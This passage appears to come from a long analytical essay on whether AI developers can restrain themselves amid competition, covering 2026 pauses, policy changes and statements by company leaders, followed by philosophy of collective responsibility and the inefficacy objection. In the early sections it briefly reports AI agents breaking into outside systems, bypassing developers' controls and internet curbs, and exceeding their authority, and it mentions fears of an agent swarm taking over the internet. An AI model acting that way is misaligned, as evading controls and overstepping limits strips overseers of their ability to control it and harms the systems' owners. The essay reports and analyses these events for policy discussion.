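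Open models are harder to oversee. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, lets anyone run and modify it without permission. This benefits researchers and small businesses, who don't have to rely on a few large companies. But neither the developer nor a regulator can recall the copies, so the power to withdraw a model does little once its weights are public. Any effective check has to happen before publication, and a strict one would burden open developers more than companies that can correct a model after release.

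American rules also couldn't stop people from downloading Chinese open models, which according to Hot Air can cost a thirtieth as much to use. If legislation held back only American open models, many users might switch to Chinese ones that no American agency had tested. Europe avoids some of this problem by applying the same duties to any company that offers a sufficiently capable model there, open or closed, wherever the company is based. But a Chinese developer with no European business could still put its model on the internet. Regulators could make European companies stop using it but would have little power over the developer.

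## Whether companies can hold back on their own

Several AI companies held something back in 2026, so competition and the need for profit do not make restraint impossible. It may still be true that companies hold back only for short periods, usually after something has gone wrong, and only as far as they can without falling behind. The record fits this claim fairly well, but it overrepresents pauses because companies announce them and seldom announce a decision to carry on.

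### Anthropic withdraws a pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle dangerous capabilities in its models. It used to contain a pledge to pause development if Anthropic didn't have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

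The exemption follows the logic of the basic race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. A company that stops while an equally capable rival carries on may change only who builds the dangerous system. But leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a promise that depends on a significant lead will seldom apply. The old pledge mattered most when stopping would hurt the company, and the new policy exempts the company in that situation.

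The exemption is the clearest sign in 2026 that competition weakens restraint, because it depends on what competitors are doing. Anthropic still paused some of its work later in the year, but outsiders could no longer cite a promise that required it to.

### Pauses after the summer's incidents

In the summer and early autumn, AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems or got around their developers' controls, mostly during testing and training. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed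 on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later, so the pause didn't prevent the release, though it may have delayed it.

Anthropic described its own pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, had stopped using its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

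OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press tied it to earlier incidents. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it set no date. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that this pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, but they didn't say how long it lasted.

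On 28 September news broke that OpenAI had also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. The decision looks like a real sacrifice, because OpenAI had already paid to train the model and was weeks away from selling it. It was also partly ordinary quality control, since the model had exceeded its authority in internal tests and customers don't want software that does that.

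These cases show that a developer can stop quickly when it wants to, but not how much of the restraint was voluntary, because journalists, outside investigators and politicians were already paying attention to the incidents. Pausing after an accident is a sound policy only if people can recover from the first one.

### What the chief executives said in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) argued that the whole industry must improve its models more slowly, not just pause after accidents. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what badly aligned systems might do. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought that spending an extra year or two on safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

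Anthropic committed to only one part of Amodei's plan, which was to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The rest depended on agreements between companies and between governments. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for a good reason.

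Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety and security, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Evaluators can check whether a company keeps a promise to slow down, but none of these men made one in his reply.

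### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that customers can still use all of the current models. (Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports a pause in general releases as well. That is hard to square with its statement that Anthropic has kept releasing models in recent months, and most other accounts describe only a delay in training.)

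Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, as part of this work, Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of the dozens it moved earlier.

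Amodei called six weeks "substantial", and it is a large part of a lead of a few months, but it is modest compared with the pace of progress. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit Anthropic invited to study its internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double speed, a year with six weeks removed still brings 92 weeks of progress at the old rate (46 × 2), compared with 104 for a full year. The real loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can continue other research while it delays pretraining.

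Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, calls the company's own version "far shorter". The difference between the wait Anthropic will adopt alone and the wait it wants for everyone is a rough measure of how far competition limits it.

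Altman and Brockman published their statement on the same day and proposed two principles. Developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. They should also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new threshold of capability. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI argues that without shared standards, a more careful company puts itself at a disadvantage.

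Both companies were therefore asking for rules that would bind their rivals too. Sensible parties do this in a collective action problem. It also suits a company that wants credit for caution without giving up much. Amodei wrote, in a passage that thezvi quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

### Did investors reward caution?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. This added about $190 billion to the company's value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investors' website. If investors punished companies for being cautious, the price should have fallen.

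But the shares were already rising. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that they had gained roughly 11% on the previous trading day and were up more than 3% before the market opened on Monday. Anthropic was about to join share indexes run by MSCI, and funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it. Investors were also speculating that November's revenue had beaten expectations.

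Anthropic was also rumoured to have made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though it hadn't confirmed this and some experts thought the rumours overblown. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) records that shares in cybersecurity companies jumped on the same day, with Cloudflare up 11.8% and Palo Alto Networks up 10.1%. A delay in training Claude would give investors little reason to buy these shares, so the news about encryption probably explains part of the day's trading.

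Economists try to separate such influences with an event study. They use months of past prices to estimate how a share normally moves with the market, subtract that expected movement from the actual change on the day, and compare the remainder with the share's usual daily swings. Anthropic had been on the stock market for only seven trading days, and its price had ranged from $73.85 to $115.10. That history is too short and volatile to establish what a normal day looks like. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that investors are still working out how to value the company.

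Even a clean measurement would be hard to interpret. Amodei's essay combined a delay with proposals for laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals, so investors may have disliked the delay but welcomed the proposed laws. They may also tolerate a delay of six weeks but not one of a year. The rise does suggest that the announcement caused no panic, since any damage it did was smaller than the effect of everything else that day. Finding out whether investors punish caution will require more delays, at several listed companies, and tracking prices for longer.

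### The race to the top

Amodei uses an argument he calls the race to the top to defend building a technology he considers dangerous. He argues that a careful company at the frontier can make its rivals more careful, because they can adopt the safety techniques it publishes and must match its good practices to compete for staff. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

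Companies seem to copy one another. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its *Preparedness Framework* in December, and Google DeepMind with its *Frontier Safety Framework* the next May. In September 2026 OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, and within three weeks six companies had signed the White House accord, which includes outside evaluators. Exceptions can spread too. In 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its own restraint depend on what competitors did.

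The mechanism should work best for practices that are visible and do little to slow a company down. An engineer may prefer a company that publishes its safety tests, and a rival can publish its own without falling behind. A long pause may impress some recruits, but a rival gains more by taking the paused company's customers than by pausing too.

Amodei admits that there is a tension in his strategy, because the leading company has the most influence over the others but being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, thinks this is reason enough to doubt the strategy. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it encourages its rivals to do both. He considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, so he sees little benefit in others copying them. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set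 an example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to lead. Mowshowitz also worries that some recruits may praise a practice to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

Whether taking part helps depends on two effects that nobody has measured. Suppose a careful company's example raises the chance of a safe outcome by ten percentage points, but its participation brings superintelligence forward by a year. The company has done more good than harm if a year of safety research would raise that chance by five points, but more harm than good if it would raise it by 15. Amodei himself argues for slowing down because an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The stronger his argument is, the more responsibility a company bears if it has shortened the time available.

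### Are the calls for a slowdown strategic?

Alberto lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one interpretation of Amodei's September essay, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. The timing is a reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had already submitted confidential draft papers for its share sale when the essay appeared. The sale went on to raise $81 billion. A warning that a product may soon be powerful enough to threaten the world also advertises the product's power.

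Statements alone can't show whether a company is sincere, because an insincere executive could have written the same essay. Actions that set back a company's own business are better evidence. Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already collected the money, and it is moving more than 100 people away from building and running its models. OpenAI gave up an October release. Neither company's actions make much sense as pure publicity. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge in February is evidence against its sincerity, but it was hardly marketing, since a company that only wanted to look safe would have kept the pledge.

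Outsiders still can't tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A chip shortage or a technical fault could also have delayed pretraining from November to January, and a company in that position would be tempted to describe the delay as caution. There is no evidence that this happened at Anthropic, but the possibility is a good reason to want evaluators inside the company, who could see whether a model was ready to train and what the staff did during the delay.

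A company's motives matter mostly for predicting what it will do next. If it slows down to protect its reputation, it will probably speed up once people stop paying attention. Mowshowitz suggests asking Amodei whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which would help to reveal his position. Amodei opposes a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if everyone stopped.

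### What delay might cost

Some people think developers shouldn't hold back even if they can. People have made most technologies safe by using them and fixing what went wrong. OpenAI applied this reasoning to AI in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), arguing that releasing less powerful systems early would let society adapt and the company learn from experience. If developers withhold their models for years and then release a far more capable one, the first mistakes may be much larger. The incidents of 2026 support the argument up to a point, since they did little damage and led to investigations, pauses and tighter controls.

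Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, discusses the limits of learning from mistakes in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), including one he calls the King Lear problem. Shakespeare's king learns how two of his daughters will treat him only after he has given them his power. Similarly, an AI system might behave well while people can correct it and badly once they can't, and no earlier trial would reveal the difference.

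Learning from a model's failures also takes time, and a developer gains little from them if it trains its next model before it understands them. The argument therefore supports taking small steps with pauses between them. Anthropic's delay is compatible with this, since people can keep studying the current models in the meantime. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the relevant failures. He compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria, but says today's models offer almost endless material.

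A careful company may also lose its lead to a careless one. In *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022), Karnofsky describes developers who may set off a disaster if they hurry but may fall behind less careful rivals if they don't. A year later, in *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that he would choose a worldwide pause if it were up to him but was less sure about a partial one.

However, a company doesn't lose its lead by delaying for less time than it is ahead, and some delays protect the lead. Anthropic is waiting partly to make its weights harder to steal, and a rival that stole them would catch up immediately. Another problem is that every company can use this argument. If five companies each consider themselves the most careful, all five will conclude that they mustn't slow down, and at least four will be wrong about being the most careful.

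The most serious harm from delay is that some people would die of diseases that AI might have cured in time. Amodei, who wants to slow down anyway, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without radical advances in medicine everyone now alive will die. Suppose people have 40 more years to live on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Even with a 90% chance of killing everyone immediately, building it would give them an average of 140 years (0.1 × 1,400). Bostrom argues that if only people alive today count, accepting a high risk of catastrophe is often worthwhile.

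That is an argument against never building superintelligence, but a much weaker one against a short delay. In many of Bostrom's own scenarios, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to improve safety to be worthwhile. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well, and would then save everyone still alive, a one-year delay is worthwhile for people alive today if it raises that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A six-week delay, during which about seven million people would die, would need to raise it by about 0.07 points. A delay would easily meet this threshold if Amodei is right about what researchers could do with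 an extra year, but not if nobody improved safety in that time.

The result is very different if future generations also count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of human extinction by one percentage point.

A company's pause can't fully justify both the fear of losing its lead and the fear of delaying cures. If its rivals carry on at the same speed, cures will arrive at about the same time, so few people will die because of the pause, though it may not make anyone much safer. If every company slows down, patients will wait longer for cures, but no company will lose its place.

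## Who is responsible when many people together produce a harm

Hundreds of people may work on a frontier AI model, and directors, investors, customers and regulators all affect how and when it comes into use. If the model caused a disaster, each of them could truthfully say they had played only a small part. This is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

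In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. The officer who should have checked them had gone to the bridge, and the captain had no warning light to tell him they were open. Managers had turned down requests for one. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the deaths, as the philosopher Christian List (2019) recounts in *Group Responsibility*. A manslaughter case against the company collapsed because English law required at least one senior manager to be personally guilty. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict a company for a gross failure in how its senior managers organised its work, even if no single manager is guilty.

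List calls such a shortfall a responsibility gap. He warns that a gap alone doesn't prove that the company is to blame, because some harms are nobody's fault. If pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre in a way no one could have foreseen, and some get hurt in the crush, it is an accident. To blame the ferry company in addition to its crew and managers, one has to show that a company is the kind of thing that can be at fault.

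### Organisations as agents

Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a corporation can itself be morally responsible for what it does. Every corporation has a structure for making decisions, which includes an organisation chart and policies that determine what counts as a decision of the company. When people act through this structure, the company acts too, and its reasons may differ from theirs. A director might vote for a merger because she wants a bonus, while the company merges to enter a new market. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), French also pointed out that some statements can be true only of groups. One example is the statement that a football club has disbanded.

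List and Philip Pettit developed a more general account in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent has beliefs about how things are, goals for how they should be, and the ability to act on those goals in light of its beliefs. A group agent is a group organised well enough to meet these conditions. List accepts that even a thermostat meets them in a very simple way. To be responsible, an agent must also be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and act on that judgement. It needs the relevant information, or reasonable access to it, and control over what it chooses. A company can meet these conditions if, for example, it has staff who monitor its models, a committee that weighs possible harm to the public, and the power to cancel a release.

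Some philosophers object that a company can't be responsible because it has no conscious mind and can't feel guilty. List agrees that companies aren't conscious, but he thinks consciousness matters for whether they have rights of their own, not for whether they can be responsible. He says companies have no such rights, and that the law should give them rights only where this benefits people (or perhaps animals).

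Control is harder to explain, since a company can do nothing unless its members act. List and Pettit reply that control is no more mysterious in groups than in individuals, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this answer incomplete. Kendy Hess and Kenneth Silver offer a more practical test, which is whether the group responds to reasons. OpenAI passed this test at least once in 2026, when it paused training after learning what its agents had done. A company would fail the test if nobody there could stop a release, whatever the evidence.

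An organisation shouldn't escape blame by failing the test. List therefore suggests that governments refuse to license a powerful organisation unless it has procedures that make it fit to bear responsibility. Under this rule, the ferry company would have had to show that it had such procedures before it carried any passengers. California's requirement for safety plans is a small step towards such a rule.

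### A decision that most members reject

A group's decisions can also differ from what its members think. Suppose that three directors agree to release a model only if its dangerous abilities are under control and its weights are secure against theft. They answer as follows:

| | Abilities under control? | Weights secure? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
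| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on the release itself, they hold the model back, even though a majority agrees that the abilities are under control and a majority agrees that the weights are secure. They would have trouble explaining this to a regulator. If they instead vote on the two conditions and then apply their rule, they release a model that two of the three think they should hold back. If there were a third condition and each director doubted a different one, the same method would release a model that every director wanted to hold back. List gives an example with this structure in which three judges find a defendant liable although none of them thinks he is.

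Whatever voting method it uses, a group that decides several connected questions democratically must sometimes overrule most of its members on at least one of them to remain consistent. List concludes that a group's judgements are its own, and that there is no general way to pass its responsibility down to the people who voted for the outcome, because there may be no such people.

This is a convincing argument that groups have judgements of their own, but a weaker one that a group can be guilty when all its members are innocent. In the version with three conditions, each director could have noticed that nobody wanted the release and asked to reconsider, but each individually chose to stay silent. They would be innocent only if they had a good reason to stick to the procedure, as judges often do. *The SANE Approach to Real Collective Responsibility* also concludes that results of this kind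 can't establish collective responsibility by themselves.

### Strangers who could have acted together

No single body runs the AI industry as a whole. In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), Virginia Held argued that people without any common organisation can still be responsible for what they fail to do together. In one of her examples, subway passengers watch one man attack another when they could easily stop him by joining forces. What they should do is obvious, and Held thinks they are responsible for not doing it.

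In a harder example, strangers find a man trapped in a collapsed building. They can't agree on how to free him, and he dies, although any of their plans would have worked. Held blames them for failing to organize themselves into a group that could choose a plan, but not for failing to carry out a particular one, since the right one wasn't obvious.

An example in Petersson's *Collective Omissions and Responsibility* (2007) shows that Held's argument needs a limit. A man dies under a girder that two people could have lifted. He would have lived if any two people had lifted it, so in that sense two people asleep in Peru have as much to do with his death as two who stood and watched. Petersson would blame only people who could have helped and knowingly chose not to.

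The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö goes further. He compares collective responsibility with strict liability, under which a manufacturer must pay for the damage a faulty product causes even if the manufacturer was careful. Petersson replies that strict liability exists to compensate victims and prevent accidents, so it can justify making a group pay but doesn't show that anyone deserves blame. He thinks the bystanders deserve blame only if they saw themselves as part of a group that could act. Schmid similarly requires that they know what they should be doing together.

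Suppose Ann and Ben are both standing by the girder and can see that it takes two people to lift it. If Ann asks Ben for help and he refuses, he is to blame and she isn't. If neither says anything, both are to blame for not asking, although neither could have lifted the girder alone. If Ben hasn't noticed the man, only Ann is to blame. Each can ask for help without the other's cooperation, so it is fair to expect it of both.

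Stanley Bates objected to Held that people who can see and talk to one another aren't a random collection. His objection makes her argument less surprising but easier to apply to AI, because the leading developers can talk to one another. Several of their chief executives say the industry should slow down, but they disagree about how. They are in much the same position as the strangers at the collapsed building. Competition law restricts what developers may agree among themselves, but they can still ask for laws that bind all of them. A developer that asks for a workable law has done something like what Ann did. One that lobbies against every such law has refused to help, unless it has good reason to think these laws would do more harm than good.

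### The case for blaming only individuals

H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948, when people were still debating whether all Germans shared the guilt for Nazi crimes. He thought that people could be guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. Jan Narveson (2002) takes a more moderate view in *Collective responsibility*. He accepts that group membership affects how people behave, but holds that any moral claim about a group must translate into claims about what particular people should do. He argues that if a group's crime didn't come down to the acts of its members, there would be no just way to divide the blame and punishment among them.

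When a company is fined, the cost falls on its shareholders, whether or not they were responsible for the harm. The maximum fine for Anthropic under the European AI Act would be about $2 billion. Shareholders would bear it in proportion to their shares, so each founder, with about 1.4% of the company, would lose about $28 million. A nurse whose pension fund held shares would lose a little too, but a manager who had approved a dangerous release and owned no shares would pay nothing.

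But having nobody to fine would be worse. Companies often outlast their employees' careers. By the time DuPont paid for decades of pollution, for instance, many of the people who had made the early decisions must have left. Victims need someone who can still pay, and regulators need someone who can change how the company works. Individualists can support large fines for companies while denying that a company is literally guilty. They can treat the company's liability as a debt, a risk that shareholders took on when they bought their shares.

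The remaining disagreement is about harms that arise from how an organisation works. The philosopher Kenneth Shockley argues that norms within the energy company Enron encouraged secrecy. An organisation's norms and incentives may lead people to do together what none of them would have done elsewhere. Punishing a few individuals and replacing them with others who face the same incentives would probably achieve little. Shockley wants to hold the company responsible for such incentives, but he thinks some members must be blameworthy too.

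More individuals may also be at fault than the size of a disaster suggests. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, recommends describing the harm more narrowly. Perhaps nobody is responsible for the whole of an oil spill, but someone may be responsible for skipping the usual precautions while drilling the well. An executive also can't plead ignorance just because she didn't foresee which employee would make the mistake, since some failures are so common in organisations that any competent manager should expect them. Thompson still accepts that the harm often exceeds the sum of the individual faults.

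### Companies, states, researchers and humanity

A company is the clearest example of a group agent, but its official procedures don't always determine what it does, as OpenAI's board found when it dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. Working out who was responsible for a release therefore means finding out who could actually have stopped it.

States are group agents too. They make laws, sign treaties and keep their obligations when governments change. Disagreement between a president and a legislature doesn't alter this, since a veto is part of how the state decides. The United States can therefore be responsible, as a state, for the lack of a federal law on frontier AI safety. It doesn't follow that ordinary Americans are as responsible as a company's directors. Narveson thinks that members of a group bear less responsibility if they didn't choose to join it or can't leave. A director chose her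 job and can resign, while most citizens were born into their state and would find it hard to move to another.

AI researchers are so far only a collection of individuals. They share knowledge and attend the same conferences, but no person or body can decide for all of them. Schwenkenbecher (2014) explains in *The limits of joint duties* that a group without an established way of making decisions isn't a group agent, but its members may still be able to act together. In 1974, for example, Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked their fellow biologists to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next year, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming most of them. A profession can also become a group agent more permanently, as doctors have in countries where a medical body can take away their licences.

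Frontier AI researchers would find this harder because they work mainly for competing companies, whereas Berg's colleagues worked mostly at universities and depended on public grants. They can still organise, as OpenAI's staff did to bring Altman back. By Held's argument, researchers who know of a serious risk and can reach their colleagues may be responsible for failing to organise, even if none of them could have stopped the work alone.

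Humanity is only a collection of people, and that is unlikely to change soon. The United Nations acts for governments rather than for everyone alive, and it can't compel the most powerful of them. Most people don't know what a training run is and have no way to agree with everyone else on what to do about it. In the philosopher Violetta Igneski's account, people have a duty to prevent a harm as a group if there is evidence that they could do so and they know this or should know it. The schoolchild in Malawi doesn't meet that condition. "Humanity should have prevented this" may be true as a wish, but anyone who means it as an accusation is accusing billions of people who could have done nothing. The people to ask why the harm wasn't prevented are those who could have brought about a treaty, such as governments and their advisers.

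### What members are responsible for

Held noted that if an organised group is responsible for a failure, it doesn't follow that any particular member is. List would look at what each member knowingly and voluntarily did. Some members carry out the group's decisions, others authorise them, and founders and lawmakers may have designed the organisation. After a disastrous release, an engineer might be to blame for switching off a monitor, the directors for approving the release, and a founder for setting up a board that could never say no, while a cook in the staff canteen would almost certainly bear no blame.

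Shares of blame needn't add up to 100%. A getaway driver doesn't become less guilty because the gang recruits two more robbers. Likewise, someone who works on a dangerous project with 1,000 colleagues can't assume she bears only a thousandth of the blame.

Most philosophers who believe in collective responsibility exempt members who openly oppose what their group does, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But Juha Räikkä thinks opposition clears people only if they also stop supporting the practice, which is often very difficult. A researcher might spend the morning writing a memo against a model's release and the afternoon making that model more capable. If the company releases it anyway, she shouldn't share the blame for that decision, because she tried to prevent it. But she still helped build the model.

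### Hiding behind the group

Critics of collective responsibility fear that individuals will use it to escape blame. Thompson points out that if only the organisation is responsible, either all of its members are equally to blame or none is. His example is the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which deliberately avoided blaming individuals. It wrote that "information was not shared" without explaining who should have shared it, so the people who later had to reform the agencies couldn't tell which jobs to change.

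Thompson would name the responsible people in advance. After a failure, investigators would separate individuals' mistakes from the organisation's faults, and specific people would then have the job of watching for such faults and correcting them. If they neglected the job, it would be clear whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the next disaster. Under the White House accord, each AI company gives a similar job to a committee of its board. By Thompson's reasoning, naming one director would be better.

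Psychologists have found that people hold back when others could act instead, which they call diffusion of responsibility. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), John Darley and Bibb Latané had students in separate rooms talk over an intercom, then played a recording in which one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

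Only 52 students took part in this comparison, but later studies support the general result. *The bystander-effect* (Fischer and colleagues, 2011) pooled experiments with more than 7,700 participants in total and found a moderate effect on average, which was smaller when the emergency was dangerous. Real crowds help more often than these findings might suggest. *Would I be helped?* (Philpot and colleagues, 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander stepped in during 91% of them, and this was more likely when more people were present.

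The findings are compatible, because a victim usually needs only one helper. If five people each have a 31% chance of helping, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one will help is 84%, almost the same as the 85% chance with a single bystander. But if the victim needs two helpers, as the man under the girder does, the chance is only 49%. It would be more than 99% if each of the five were as likely to help as a lone bystander. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore do the most damage where people have to act together, as they would to end a race. Helping a stranger is very different from changing an industry, though, and the students couldn't talk to one another during the emergency.

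A duty to organise is harder for members of a group to evade, because each person has the whole duty. If the duty to call for help were divided among five bystanders, none of them would have to make the call. The duty requires people only to raise the alarm, ask others to join in and support a way of deciding what to do, as far as they can without unreasonable sacrifice. Once the group has organised and given each member a task, each member's main duty is to do that task. If Ann calls out and nobody comes, the man under the girder still dies, but she has done what this duty requires.

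## The argument that one person makes no difference

An employee who asks her colleagues to act together may find that few of them respond. She then has to decide whether to refuse to work on a dangerous project anyway. One of the company's customers might wonder in the same way whether to cancel a subscription. The inefficacy objection is the argument that neither of them has a duty to act, because one person's act makes no difference to the outcome:

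1. Whether the harm happens depends on what a large number of people do.
2. The outcome will be the same whether or not I take part.
3. If the outcome will be the same, the harm gives me no reason to stay out.
4. Nothing else gives me a duty to stay out.
5. Therefore, I have no duty to stay out.

If a thousand employees accept this argument, they will all keep working, and they may cause a disaster that they could have prevented together. The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, points out that if the argument is sound, people have no duty, and not even a weak moral reason, to do their part.

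Critics disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Shelly Kagan rejects premise 2, Nefsky rejects premise 3 and Christopher Kutz rejects premise 4.

### Too small or replaceable

People who say "it makes no difference" may mean that their share is too small to matter, or that someone else will do the same thing if they don't. The British philosopher Jonathan Glover separated these claims in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A scientist who works on chemical weapons may do a large share of the work, so his excuse has to be that another scientist would have taken the job. This argument from replaceability matters most when people choose their work. A driver can say that one journey hardly affects the climate, but not that someone else would have made the journey in her place.

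Sometimes a share only seems small. If you save one person from a famine, you save a whole life, however many people you can't reach. Glover thinks very large problems paralyse the imagination and make people overlook this.

Other shares really are tiny. In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts. Each of the 100 plates holds 100 beans, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager can tell the difference any one bandit makes, but the villagers all go as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm comes in degrees, an act too small to notice still counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm, so if 100 such acts make a visible difference, each does a hundredth of the damage.

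He doesn't apply this principle to outcomes with a sharp threshold, such as elections. AI could cause harms of both kinds. If thousands of people use chatbots to fill the internet with false reviews, the damage grows with each review. But a company either halts a project or continues it, so a refusal that doesn't change the company's decision doesn't partly halt the project.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

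In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a thousand torturers who each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on a machine a thousand times. No single turn makes the pain noticeably worse, but by the end the victim is in agony. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks they act just as wrongly as before.

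He blames the opposite conclusion on mistakes in "moral mathematics". He lists five:

1. Giving everyone an equal share of the total. If five people together save 25 lives, each seems to have saved five. But if four people would have been enough, the fifth should have gone to save someone else.
2. Looking only at single acts. One man gives his victim a deadly poison, and another kills the victim before it works. Neither man made the difference between life and death, but together they did.
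3. Ignoring small chances, even when they affect very many people or come up very often.
4. Ignoring small effects on very many people.
5. Ignoring effects that nobody can notice.

To correct the second mistake, Parfit says that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. He counts only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. Without this limit, the group could include Fred Astaire, since the victim would also have lived if both killers *and Fred Astaire* had acted differently.

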